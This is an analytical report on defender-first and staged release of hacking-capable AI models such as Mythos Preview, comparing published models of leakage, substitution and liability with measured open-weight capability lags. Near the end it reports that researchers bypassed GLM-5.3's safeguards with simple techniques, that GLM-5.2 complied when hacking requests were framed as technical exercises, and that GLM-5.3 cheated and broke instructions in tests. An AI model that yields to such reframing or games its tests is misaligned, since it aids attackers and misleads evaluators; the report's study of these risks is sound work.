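Commey's model of a defender-first window, the period when selected defenders have an AI model before the public does, leaves out leaks from the recipients. If the assumed 2% is roughly correct, the table suggests this omission matters little for ten recipients but a great deal for several hundred.

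Counting only the approved recipients can also understate the risk. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a small group got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. Fortune (2026) reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, so even a developer with no outside partners would have faced some risk.

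Leaks aren't fully independent either, since a flaw in a shared login system could expose the model through many partners at once. The risk also varies between partners, and a large bank may protect its access far better than a small software project. Anthropic requires new partners to meet its security standards, which should reduce the average risk but doesn't make the risk the same for every partner.

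How a capability spreads after a leak depends on what leaked. If someone shares a stolen login, the developer can cut off everyone using it if it notices. But someone with stolen weights can publish them, which practically completes the spread in one step. In an epidemic model, this person would be an extreme superspreader whose contacts include the whole population.

### Widening access in stages

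Staged access adds holders over time, so the leak risk depends on how many there are and how long each has had access. If each leaks at 2% a year, the expected number of leaks is 0.02 times the total holder-years, and the chance of none at all is

e^(−0.02 × holder-years)

Anthropic began with roughly 50 organisations in early April 2026 and announced about 150 more on 2 June. A similar schedule, with 50 holders for two months and 200 for the next four, adds up to 75 holder-years and gives a 22% chance of no leak in six months. Keeping the group at 50 throughout would raise that chance to 61%, and admitting all 200 on the first day would lower it to 14%. Starting small helps only a little in this example because most of the holder-years come after the group quadruples. The benefit of expanding is that 150 more organisations can look for flaws in their own software.

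A new holder adds less risk the later it gets access. Suppose that an equivalent open-weight model is due after six months. Adding 150 organisations at the start creates 1.5 expected leaks before that date. Adding them with one month left creates 0.25, and a leak then can shorten the delay by no more than a month. Developers therefore have a reason to make later stages larger, especially if they see that a competitor is close to matching the capability. They do best to give the early places to organisations whose repairs protect the most people, since every early holder adds the same risk in this calculation.

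If a confirmed leak of the weights has given attackers the model, keeping other defenders out no longer delays those attackers. It may still delay less capable attackers who can't get the leaked copy, so the developer would need to know how far the copy has spread before opening access to everyone.

Limiting leaks becomes much harder at the scale that defenders may eventually need. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities. With 200,000 holders, a 2% yearly leak rate per holder means an average of 4,000 leaks a year. Keeping the average at one leak a year would require a rate of 0.0005%, which no vetting process seems likely to achieve. A developer would therefore have to assume that some users will leak or misuse their access, and rely on monitoring, safeguards and the power to cut people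 off.

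## Published models of withholding and staged release

A restriction rarely delays everyone equally, and the delay helps only if somebody uses it. Three models published in 2026 examine who gains time from a restriction and what defenders can do with that time. Two others examine how long a restriction can last as AI models become cheaper to build. They reach different conclusions about delay, partly because they make different assumptions about leakage.

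### Who waits longest for a substitute

Commey divides the people affected by a restriction into three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, look for a substitute when a developer denies them access. Opportunistic attackers mostly don't, but more of them become active when a capable model is cheap and easy to get. Defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software.

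The developer can keep the model on a controlled platform, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them immediately with minimal restrictions.

Under a restriction, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find substitutes at a constant hazard rate λ. The baseline uses the earlier rate of 0.95 a year for attackers and a rate of 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43. Both rates are illustrative assumptions.

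To compare the groups, Commey adds up the time each can expect to have the capability, giving less weight to time further in the future. If that weight falls at a rate ρ (rho) per year, the share of all weighted time in which a group has the capability is

share = λ/(λ + ρ)

With ρ at 0.35, this share is 73% for attackers and 67% for defenders. If the developer published the weights on the first day and everyone could use them at once, both shares would be 100%. The share rises with λ for any value of ρ, so a restriction gives sophisticated attackers more time with the capability than defenders, on average, if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. At the baseline rates, defenders would still find a substitute first in 42% of cases.

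With the same rates, one year of restriction leaves a 39% chance that attackers still have no substitute for the model and a 50% chance that defenders have none. If the model is equally useful to both, an immediate release would help defenders more.

### Why faster attackers don't settle the case for release

Opportunistic attackers are the main reason for caution. Few of them would find a substitute if the capability were withheld, so a public release gives them nearly the whole capability. A release can therefore increase total harm even if it helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers.

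The AI model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to attackers. Measured after one year, release adds 0.68 units to attackers' capability and 0.61 to defenders', even though attackers are much more likely to have found a substitute by then. Because nobody can recall published weights, Commey adds a one-time penalty to both open-weight policies.

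In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, these considerations combine into a single threshold. Release is better than permanent control if attackers find substitutes faster than

λ* = ρ × θ/(1 − θ)

Release breaks even if attackers would hold the capability anyway for a share θ (theta) of the weighted time. More opportunistic misuse raises θ, while larger benefits to defenders lower it. With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, or an average wait of 2.9 years. With θ at 0.8, the threshold is 1.4 a year, so release is better only if attackers would otherwise wait less than about nine months on average.

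There may be no threshold. If misuse is severe enough, θ is 1 or more, and control is better no matter how quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the benefits of release are large enough, θ is zero or less, and release is better even if those attackers never find any.

In the extreme case, a state agency already has an equivalent model. Restricting another copy doesn't reduce what the agency can do, but it may leave defenders without a useful tool. The restriction is then worthwhile only if the misuse by others and the lasting losses it prevents outweigh the protection it takes away from defenders.

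### How often a defender-first window works

Giving defenders a model early protects nobody until they have used it to find flaws, written repairs and installed them. Commey represents this work by a deployment rate μ (mu), so the average time to finish is 1/μ. A window of length T succeeds if a defender finishes before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The chance of that is

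μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T))

where λ is now the attackers' rate. The fraction at the front is the chance that the defender wins the race if there is no deadline. The bracket is the chance that either side finishes within the window.

The baseline μ is 2.5 a year, so a defender takes about five months on average. With λ at 0.95, a one-year window succeeds 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast attackers (λ = 4), the same window succeeds only 11% of the time. The table adds results for other window lengths and two variations on the baseline, calculated from the same formula.

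| Length of window | Baseline | Defenders twice as fast | Attackers half as fast | Slow defenders, fast attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 65% | 44% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 80% | 65% | 10% |
| 12 months | 70% | 84% | 80% | 11% |
| 24 months | 72% | 84% | 84% | 11% |

At the baseline, most of the benefit comes in the first six months, and a second year adds only two percentage points. In a short window, doubling defenders' speed helps far more than halving attackers' speed. Over two years the two changes help equally, because the result then depends almost entirely on the ratio of μ to λ.

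Mythos Preview had about a two-month head start before Anthropic opened a model of the same class to the public. At the baseline rates, a two-month window succeeds 32% of the time. That figure may understate the protection, because the formula assumes that a public release gives attackers the full capability, and the public model had safeguards.

These figures describe one representative defender. If ten defenders work independently at the baseline rate, the chance that all ten finish before attackers find a substitute is 36%, even with no deadline. An attacker who needs just one unprotected target could therefore succeed in most cases where the typical defender is safe.

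Commey leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, failed repairs, and differences in how quickly organisations install repairs. Leaks are easy to add to the model, assuming every leak reaches the attackers. At the 2% yearly leak rate per holder assumed earlier, 50 recipients add 1 to λ and 200 add 4. This lowers the chance that a given recipient finishes in time during a one-year window from 70% to 56% with 50 recipients and to 34% with 200.

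The larger group may still be the better choice. On average, about 67 of the 200 recipients would finish their repairs in time, compared with 28 of the 50. But attackers would also get the model sooner, which endangers everyone outside the group. The choice depends on how many people each recipient's repairs protect.

### Which policy comes out best

With baseline inputs, the best option in Commey's full model is a defender-first window of 1.72 years. Publishing the weights immediately with safeguards ranks a close second, followed by controlled access and then minimally restricted weights. By the formula above, defenders gain little from the second year, so most of the benefit late in the window must come from postponing the harms of public release, such as opportunistic misuse. Commey limited the window to two years and cautions against reading 1.72 as a recommendation.

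Safeguards matter in this comparison even though users can remove them. Sophisticated attackers do remove them, but the baseline assumes that safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse. It also assumes that they reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%.

Commey then ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which combinations Commey chose to include, so they don't measure how likely each policy is to be right. With narrower ranges for the inputs, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. With wider ranges it was best in 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4%.

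The amount of opportunistic misuse affected how often controlled access was best more than the speed of sophisticated attackers did. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest. Its share fell only from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of attacker speeds to 12.9% in the fastest. At least within these ranges, a developer deciding whether to publish weights would therefore learn more from a good estimate of opportunistic misuse than from a better estimate of when a foreign intelligence agency will catch up.

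Some inputs never varied, including the discount rate and the ranking of the policies by general benefits such as privacy and competition. Commey calls that ranking the most consequential structural assumption. Controlled access has the lowest general benefits in every combination, which critics of open weights might dispute.

### A lead of one model generation

Software security already has a version of the defender-first window. People who discover a flaw customarily give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. That head start shrinks if attackers can use AI to find the same flaw. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) propose giving defenders access to the AI model before attackers instead.

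The paper describes the release as a game in which the developer moves first by choosing the length of the window. A defender and an attacker then race to patch or exploit the same software flaws over 48 weeks, each taking one action a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit. Each attempt has a fixed chance of success that depends on the AI model in use.

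If a step succeeds with probability k each week, it takes 1/k weeks on average. Adding up the average times for the steps shows why the window helps. The table uses the success rates that Landolt and colleagues adopted for Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone without access to Mythos Preview has to use Claude Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
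|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the new model to both sides speeds up both, but it widens the attacker's lead from 1.5 weeks to about three. Giving it only to the defender puts the defender ahead by 1.5 weeks. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's welfare depends on the capability gap between the two sides, and hardly at all on the level they share.

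They attribute the attacker's lead under equal access to the defender's longer list of steps, but that can't be the whole explanation. By the same calculations, a defender using OpenAI's older GPT-4o would ship a patch in about 35 weeks, while an attacker using it would need about 39 weeks to produce an exploit. The attacker is faster only with later models, because the models' estimated success rates improve most at writing exploits. The case for a window therefore depends on those estimates as well as on the number of steps.

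The danger also continues after a patch ships, because users in this model take nine weeks to install it everywhere. An attacker arriving 1.5 weeks after the patch would, on average, find more than 80% of systems still exposed. This helps explain why the estimated benefit is moderate. With two flaws, the best window cuts the model's measure of attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27.

Patches also create an outside channel. By comparing the old and new versions of a program, an attacker can work out what the patch repaired and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. With one flaw, the attacker's reliance on this method peaked at 21%. With two, it peaked at 54%, because the defender could release a patch for one flaw while the attacker was still working on the other, and the attacker could then copy from that patch. The attacker stopped using the method when users installed patches within about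 two weeks. In an epidemic, by contrast, vaccinating one person doesn't help the virus infect another.

For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculated a best window of 24 weeks with two flaws and 12 weeks with one. They also redrew the success rates at random 150 times for each of four successive model releases. A defender-first window was best in 80–95% of draws, most often for Mythos Preview.

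That range covers uncertainty about the success rates but not about leakage. In this model, the attacker can't steal the new AI system, buy access to it or find a substitute before the window ends. Commey assumes an attacker rate of 0.95 a year, which gives a sophisticated attacker a 35% chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks. If that happened, the defender would lose the lead early, although any patches already installed would still help.

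The length of the window also depends on how much each week of delay costs the developer. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on this cost, so they chose a value from the range where the model's optimal window is of intermediate length. They found that a higher cost shortens the window. A defender-first window remained best for Mythos Preview at every cost they examined, so the choice of policy is better supported than the 24-week figure.

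A developer acting in its own interest may not choose the best window for society. Landolt and colleagues expect that a developer could end the window too soon because it bears the cost of delay. Commey points out that a company that earns subscription income from a controlled platform may instead restrict access for longer than defenders need, while one that wants to undercut a competitor may publish too early.

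### Liability and attackers who hurry

Defenders' speed is a fixed input in both of these models. In practice it depends on how much they spend, and they may spend too little if other people bear the cost of a breach. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who search for the same unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs each flaw it finds, while the attacker needs only one to cause a breach. A defender-first window gives the bank time to search alone, and liability for harm determines how hard it searches.

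Gans finds that holding the bank liable for only part of the harm it fails to prevent can be better than holding it liable for all of it, even with a window, because the attacker reacts to the repairs it expects. Suppose, for illustration, that the bank removes 2% of its remaining flaws a week. An attacker who waits ten weeks will still find about 82% of them. If higher liability makes the bank remove 10% a week, only about 35% will be left, so the attacker has a strong reason to search now. The bank's extra spending can then exceed the harm it prevents.

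The attacker can't hurry in response until it has the model, so a longer window gives the bank more time to work harder first. This makes higher liability more useful, or at least no less useful. In the main case Gans analyses, where the bank starts with few flaws, full liability is the best choice if the window is long enough.

But a long window also delays everyone else who could benefit from the model. When wider access is valuable enough, Gans finds that a shorter window with partial liability can be better. Depending on the inputs, the best combination may involve withholding the model, releasing it in stages or releasing it immediately. Better search tools for both sides make staged access the best choice in more cases, but the best window isn't necessarily longer.

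Commey's formula suggests how much the attacker's reaction could matter. If liability made defenders 40% faster, a one-year window at the baseline would succeed 78% of the time instead of 70%. If attackers responded by looking for substitutes 40% faster as well, the figure would be 72%, and most of the gain would be lost. This is only an analogy, because Gans studies the search for flaws, not for substitute models, but an attacker who expects widespread repairs would have a reason to speed up both searches.

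In the simple epidemic model, a coming vaccine doesn't make the virus spread faster. But an attacker who knows that defenders have early access might work faster, so announcing a defender-first window could shorten the delay. A developer could reduce this risk by saying little about which software its partners are repairing, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the window was working.

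### Falling costs and overloaded enforcement

When a single developer withholds a capability, the delay lasts until the developer ends it or a substitute arrives. Governments can try to keep the capability scarce for longer by limiting who can buy advanced chips or rent computing power. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, models how falling costs affect such controls.

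Each actor in the model compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, the number of actors who want the capability rises further above the number the government is prepared to accept, and someone has to monitor or stop the rest. Controls can therefore weaken without any change in policy, and they fail if they require more enforcement than the government can sustain.

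Suppose that ten actors want a forbidden capability today, that their number triples every year as costs fall, and that the authorities can do 20 times as much enforcement as they do now. If the enforcement work grows in proportion to the number of actors, the authorities would reach their limit after only 2.7 years. Doubling their capacity would delay this by less than eight months.

They would do much better if the work of enforcement grew only with the square root of the number of actors. In that case, they would reach the limit after 5.5 years. Checking customers at a few large cloud companies might scale this way, but investigating each suspected group separately probably wouldn't. Sytsma recommends investing in methods whose workload rises slowly as the number of actors grows.

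Raising the cost of the capability also helps, but mainly by deterring actors for whom it was barely worth acquiring. A wealthy state that values it highly will pay the higher price. In Sytsma's model, failure requires several conditions to hold at once, and policy can influence most of them. Even so, Sytsma expects export controls and similar measures to give governments only limited time, which they should use to build other defences.

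Those defences should concentrate on whatever else an attacker needs besides the model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, where governments could control laboratory equipment and check orders for synthetic DNA. Such materials may remain scarce after the AI capability has spread. Restricting models is therefore more useful, because it provides time to set up controls that could outlast the restriction. Software attacks may offer fewer such barriers because attackers need little physical equipment.

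### Why leaders may stay ahead

As training gets cheaper, a capability spreads to more developers, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. They also describe a performance effect, in which cheaper training lets a leading developer train a better model on the same budget. The leader can therefore move on to new capabilities while others reproduce its old ones.

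Suppose that a leader spends 100 times as much as a small developer, and that the computing needed for a given performance falls to a third each year. The small developer reaches today's leading performance after ln(100)/ln(3), or 4.2 years. The leader benefits from the same improvements in the meantime, so the lag stays at 4.2 years. If the leader also doubles its spending every two years, a rate that Pilz and colleagues cite, the lag grows to 4.8 years after two years.

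Leading developers also discover many of the improvements themselves and increasingly keep them secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published details of the design, data and methods behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

The leader's advantage can disappear once older models do a task nearly perfectly. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even a much better one would make little practical difference today. Something similar could happen in software security. If an older model can already find nearly every exploitable flaw in a program, defenders gain little from a newer one, and the gap that Landolt and colleagues rely on closes. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a leader could still run many more copies of its model for defence, which might help when there is a lot of software to check.

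The basic version of Pilz and colleagues' model assumes that everyone trains their own models. It leaves out hosted access, published weights and theft, which they discuss separately as faster routes. These routes seem to matter. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months in hacking. If costs fall threefold a year and this alone explained the lag, leaders would be spending less than twice as much as their followers. If the real difference in spending is larger, something besides falling costs is also helping followers catch up.

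Because of the performance effect, a leader may have a better model to give to defenders by the time the restriction on the previous one ends. A series of short restrictions could therefore keep defenders one generation ahead for years, even though each capability eventually spreads. Landolt and colleagues modelled only one release at a time, so they didn't test this. Defenders would have to finish most of their repairs during each restriction, or the backlog would grow with every new model.

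### Leakage, delay and missing data

The five models can be compared by how an outsider gets the capability while a restriction is in force.

| Model | Leakage during the restriction | Conclusion about delay |
|---|---|---|
| Commey | Substitutes arrive at a constant rate, but selected defenders never leak | A window protects those who finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute |
| Landolt and colleagues | None, although shipped patches reveal flaws | A few months of early access usually beats immediate release or an embargo |
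| Gans | The attacker is excluded until the window ends | The best length depends on liability and on the value of wider access |
| Sytsma | More actors seek the capability as its cost falls | Controls provide a limited period |
| Pilz and colleagues | Others train their own models as costs fall | Old capabilities spread, but leaders may stay ahead with new ones |

None of the three models with a defender-first window includes leaks from the defenders, so all three probably overestimate the value of admitting a large group early.

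In these models, a restriction only delays access to a capability unless the developer or government can maintain the restriction and keep substitutes away. Agreement between the models is weak evidence for this because the modellers mostly assumed it. Substitutes eventually arrive in Commey's model because their arrival rate is above zero, and capabilities spread in the models of Sytsma and of Pilz and colleagues because costs keep falling. The results about what changes the value of the delay, such as the speed of repairs, are more informative.

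Few of the inputs come from observation. Landolt and colleagues based the speed at which users install patches on an industry average of 63 days. They had five simulated security experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimate the success rates from test results and developers' documents. The experts' estimates varied, but because all five ran on the same model, they could easily share the same mistake. Sytsma calls the RAND model a stylised framework, and Commey calls the baseline values illustrative.

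The biggest unknown is how long attackers take to get a working substitute. The lag between restricted and open-weight models doesn't measure this directly, since an attacker might steal a model before an open equivalent appears or be unable to run the equivalent once it does. Commey lists other missing quantities, including how long defenders take to use their access to install protections, how many new attackers a public release creates, and how often a hosted model's safeguards block legitimate defensive work.

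Better records would help, but a few cases would still leave the attackers' rate uncertain. Suppose researchers learned exactly when attackers obtained substitutes after four comparable releases, and the average delay was 1.05 years. The 95% confidence interval for the attackers' rate would run from about 0.26 to 2.1 a year. With Commey's baseline deployment rate, the chance that a one-year window succeeds would then range from 54% to 85%. Attackers seldom announce when they acquire a capability, so even four reliable dates would be hard to collect.

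## Measured gaps and recorded leaks

The closest available measure of how long attackers wait for a substitute is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. In 2026, most estimates of this lag fell between two and seven months. Some people get a capability sooner by using a competitor's product or someone else's login, but records of such access are much poorer.

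### The British comparison of July 2026

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in two ways. The first used the set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could usually solve 18 of them, while the hardest eight usually need an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

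GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as February's best closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

The second kind of test used a simulated company network. In the one AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", a model has to complete 32 steps in order, across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a mid-range closed model that was seven months older.

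AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than narrow tasks to test on. It also couldn't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. Either failure stops an attack that the model is carrying out alone, so the seven-month gap may be the better guide to such attacks. The four-month gap seems more relevant to a skilled person who only wants help with one step.

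Open-weight models arrive later but cost less to run. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these figures from advertised prices, so real costs may differ.

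AISI warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came before those jumps. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Ho (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index for Epoch AI and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. If open-weight models had stayed on the old trend, four to seven months behind, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to reach Mythos Preview, and would have done so between March and June 2027.

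### How soon an open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview

One model came close to matching Mythos in under five months. The first claims of a match were premature. SecureWorld's *Alert* announced in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos at finding bugs, but GLM-5.2 was far behind at turning bugs into working attacks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured that second step with the ExploitBench benchmark. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far the model gets towards taking control. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

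The next candidate was Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. Kimi K3 never gained full control in the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 of them on average. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times.

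Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, which puts their release at about 28 August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model scored 54% on ExploitBench, more than double the previous version's score. In September, OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% on the same benchmark.

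| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it | ExploitBench | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected partners | 57% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | April | Public, hosted | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | June | Anyone, open weights | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | Anyone, open weights | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | Anyone, open weights | 54% | ChinaTechNews |
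| GPT-6 Astra | September | Public, hosted | 100% | OpenAI |

The last two scores come from the developers, who may have set up the test differently. Even government testers' results varied slightly, with GLM-5.2 scoring 24% in the Kimi K3 assessment, three points more than in CAISI's own report. The three-point gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could therefore be due to differences in testing alone.

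Other evaluations also put GLM-5.3 near Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks without human help. They also report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting its release as reckless, but it has less reason to exaggerate how quickly others caught up.

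Epoch AI's estimate uses a hacking index that, like Ho's, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, but caution that some scores are based on only a few tests.

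GLM-5.3 did less well on longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though the leading models did better.

An open-weight model nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits by the end of August 2026, about 143 days after Anthropic announced it on 7 April. None of these evaluations shows a match on every kind of task. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% of Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Mythos Preview was already close to CyberGym's ceiling, so the test can't distinguish between the strongest models.

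### What a lag in months measures

A measured lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Counting back from 3 December instead gives 93 days for the same two models.

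The same choice explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate and AISI's. Epoch AI seems to have counted its six to seven months back from October. The first closed models with higher scores predate the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights by only 127 and 143 days, or between four and five months. The later estimate therefore doesn't show that the gap widened after July. To judge a restriction, the count should stop when the weights are released, because after that the restriction no longer keeps the capability from people who can run them.

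Raschka's figures cover general ability, and the gap varies by developer. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model in December, was 175 days behind. Epoch AI found an average gap in general ability of four months in the first part of 2026. General ability may be a poor guide to Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, because its hacking data was reportedly removed.

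The same lag in time can also mean very different gaps in ability. On Epoch AI's hacking index, GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and Mythos Preview scored 165 in April. By October the best closed models had reached only 171. A model one month behind in April could therefore be eight points behind, more than the six points the best closed models gained over the next six months.

A lag measured at equal spending may not apply to an attacker who spends more. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* measures models by how long their hacking tasks take human experts, and puts the open-weight model GLM-5 5.7 months behind. Giving GPT-5.3-Codex a much larger budget on tasks it had failed raised the length of task it could complete half the time from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That equals about ten months of progress at the rate since 2024, a doubling every 5.7 months. Someone with an older open-weight model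 and a large budget might therefore do as well as someone with a newer model and a small budget, though the owner of the newer model can also spend more.

Users can also train an open-weight model further, which AISI did not try. In 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as good as possible at hacking and creating biological threats (*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*). That version still did worse than o3, a closed model less than four months older. One experiment on one model can't show that extra training never closes the gap, but it suggests that developers holding back isn't the only reason for the gap.

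### From a benchmark score to an attack

A high score can overstate what a model will do for an attacker. The Last Ones has no defenders watching the network and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when somebody directs it and gives it a way in. A model can also score well by cheating, without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 broke instructions in some of Irregular's tests.

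A low success rate, on the other hand, offers less protection when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. At AISI's prices, ten runs of GLM-5.2 cost less than $500. Repetition helps much less against a real network, where one failed attempt may alert the defenders.

Epoch AI ran a controlled test closer to real conditions, in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The model worked from fixes that had not yet reached users, the outside channel that Landolt and colleagues modelled.

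As Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, even that is only part of an attack, because the attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious website. Lambert had argued earlier in the autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and that little had changed in the month after its release. After a burst of serious vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it".

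In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe gives a reason why harm might not show up as a sudden jump. Most criminal groups aren't held back by any one task, so a model that builds better exploits doesn't remove their main obstacle. A fairly capable assistant for many tasks, running on private machines where nobody can cut them off, could change their work. If that is right, exploit benchmarks miss much of what makes a model useful to criminals, who could benefit from an open-weight model well before it matches the best closed one.

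I expect both effects to differ by attacker, but the public evidence doesn't separate the two effects. If no attacks are linked to a model in the month after its release, attackers may be unable to use it, they may still be preparing, or nobody may have traced their attacks to it.

### Rival developers

The quickest well-documented substitute for Mythos Preview was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released to the public on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, as reported by gentic.news, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten. Mythos Preview was clearly better on ExploitBench, so GPT-5.5 was a closer substitute for some purposes than for others.

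OpenAI then took the lead. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) describes its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber as ahead of Mythos 5 on key benchmarks in June. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, and both models nearly completed it, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

These scores exaggerate what the public received, because CAISI tested the American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their maximum capability. Customers get the models with those safeguards on. Anthropic's restriction on its own model could therefore delay outsiders only because OpenAI also limited what its customers could do. If one developer had sold the same capability without effective safeguards, the delay would have ended that day for everyone able to pay.

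GLM-5.3 came closest to that. Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models. Z.ai had said it trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor its work. Once the weights were public, users could run the model without any of these protections.

In tests, the previous version's refusals depended heavily on how a request was worded. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit organisation. CAISI found that it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused when asked to develop exploits as a technical exercise. Its compliance with technical requests matters more, because an attacker has no reason to state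 a malicious purpose.

### Unauthorised access, copying and resold accounts

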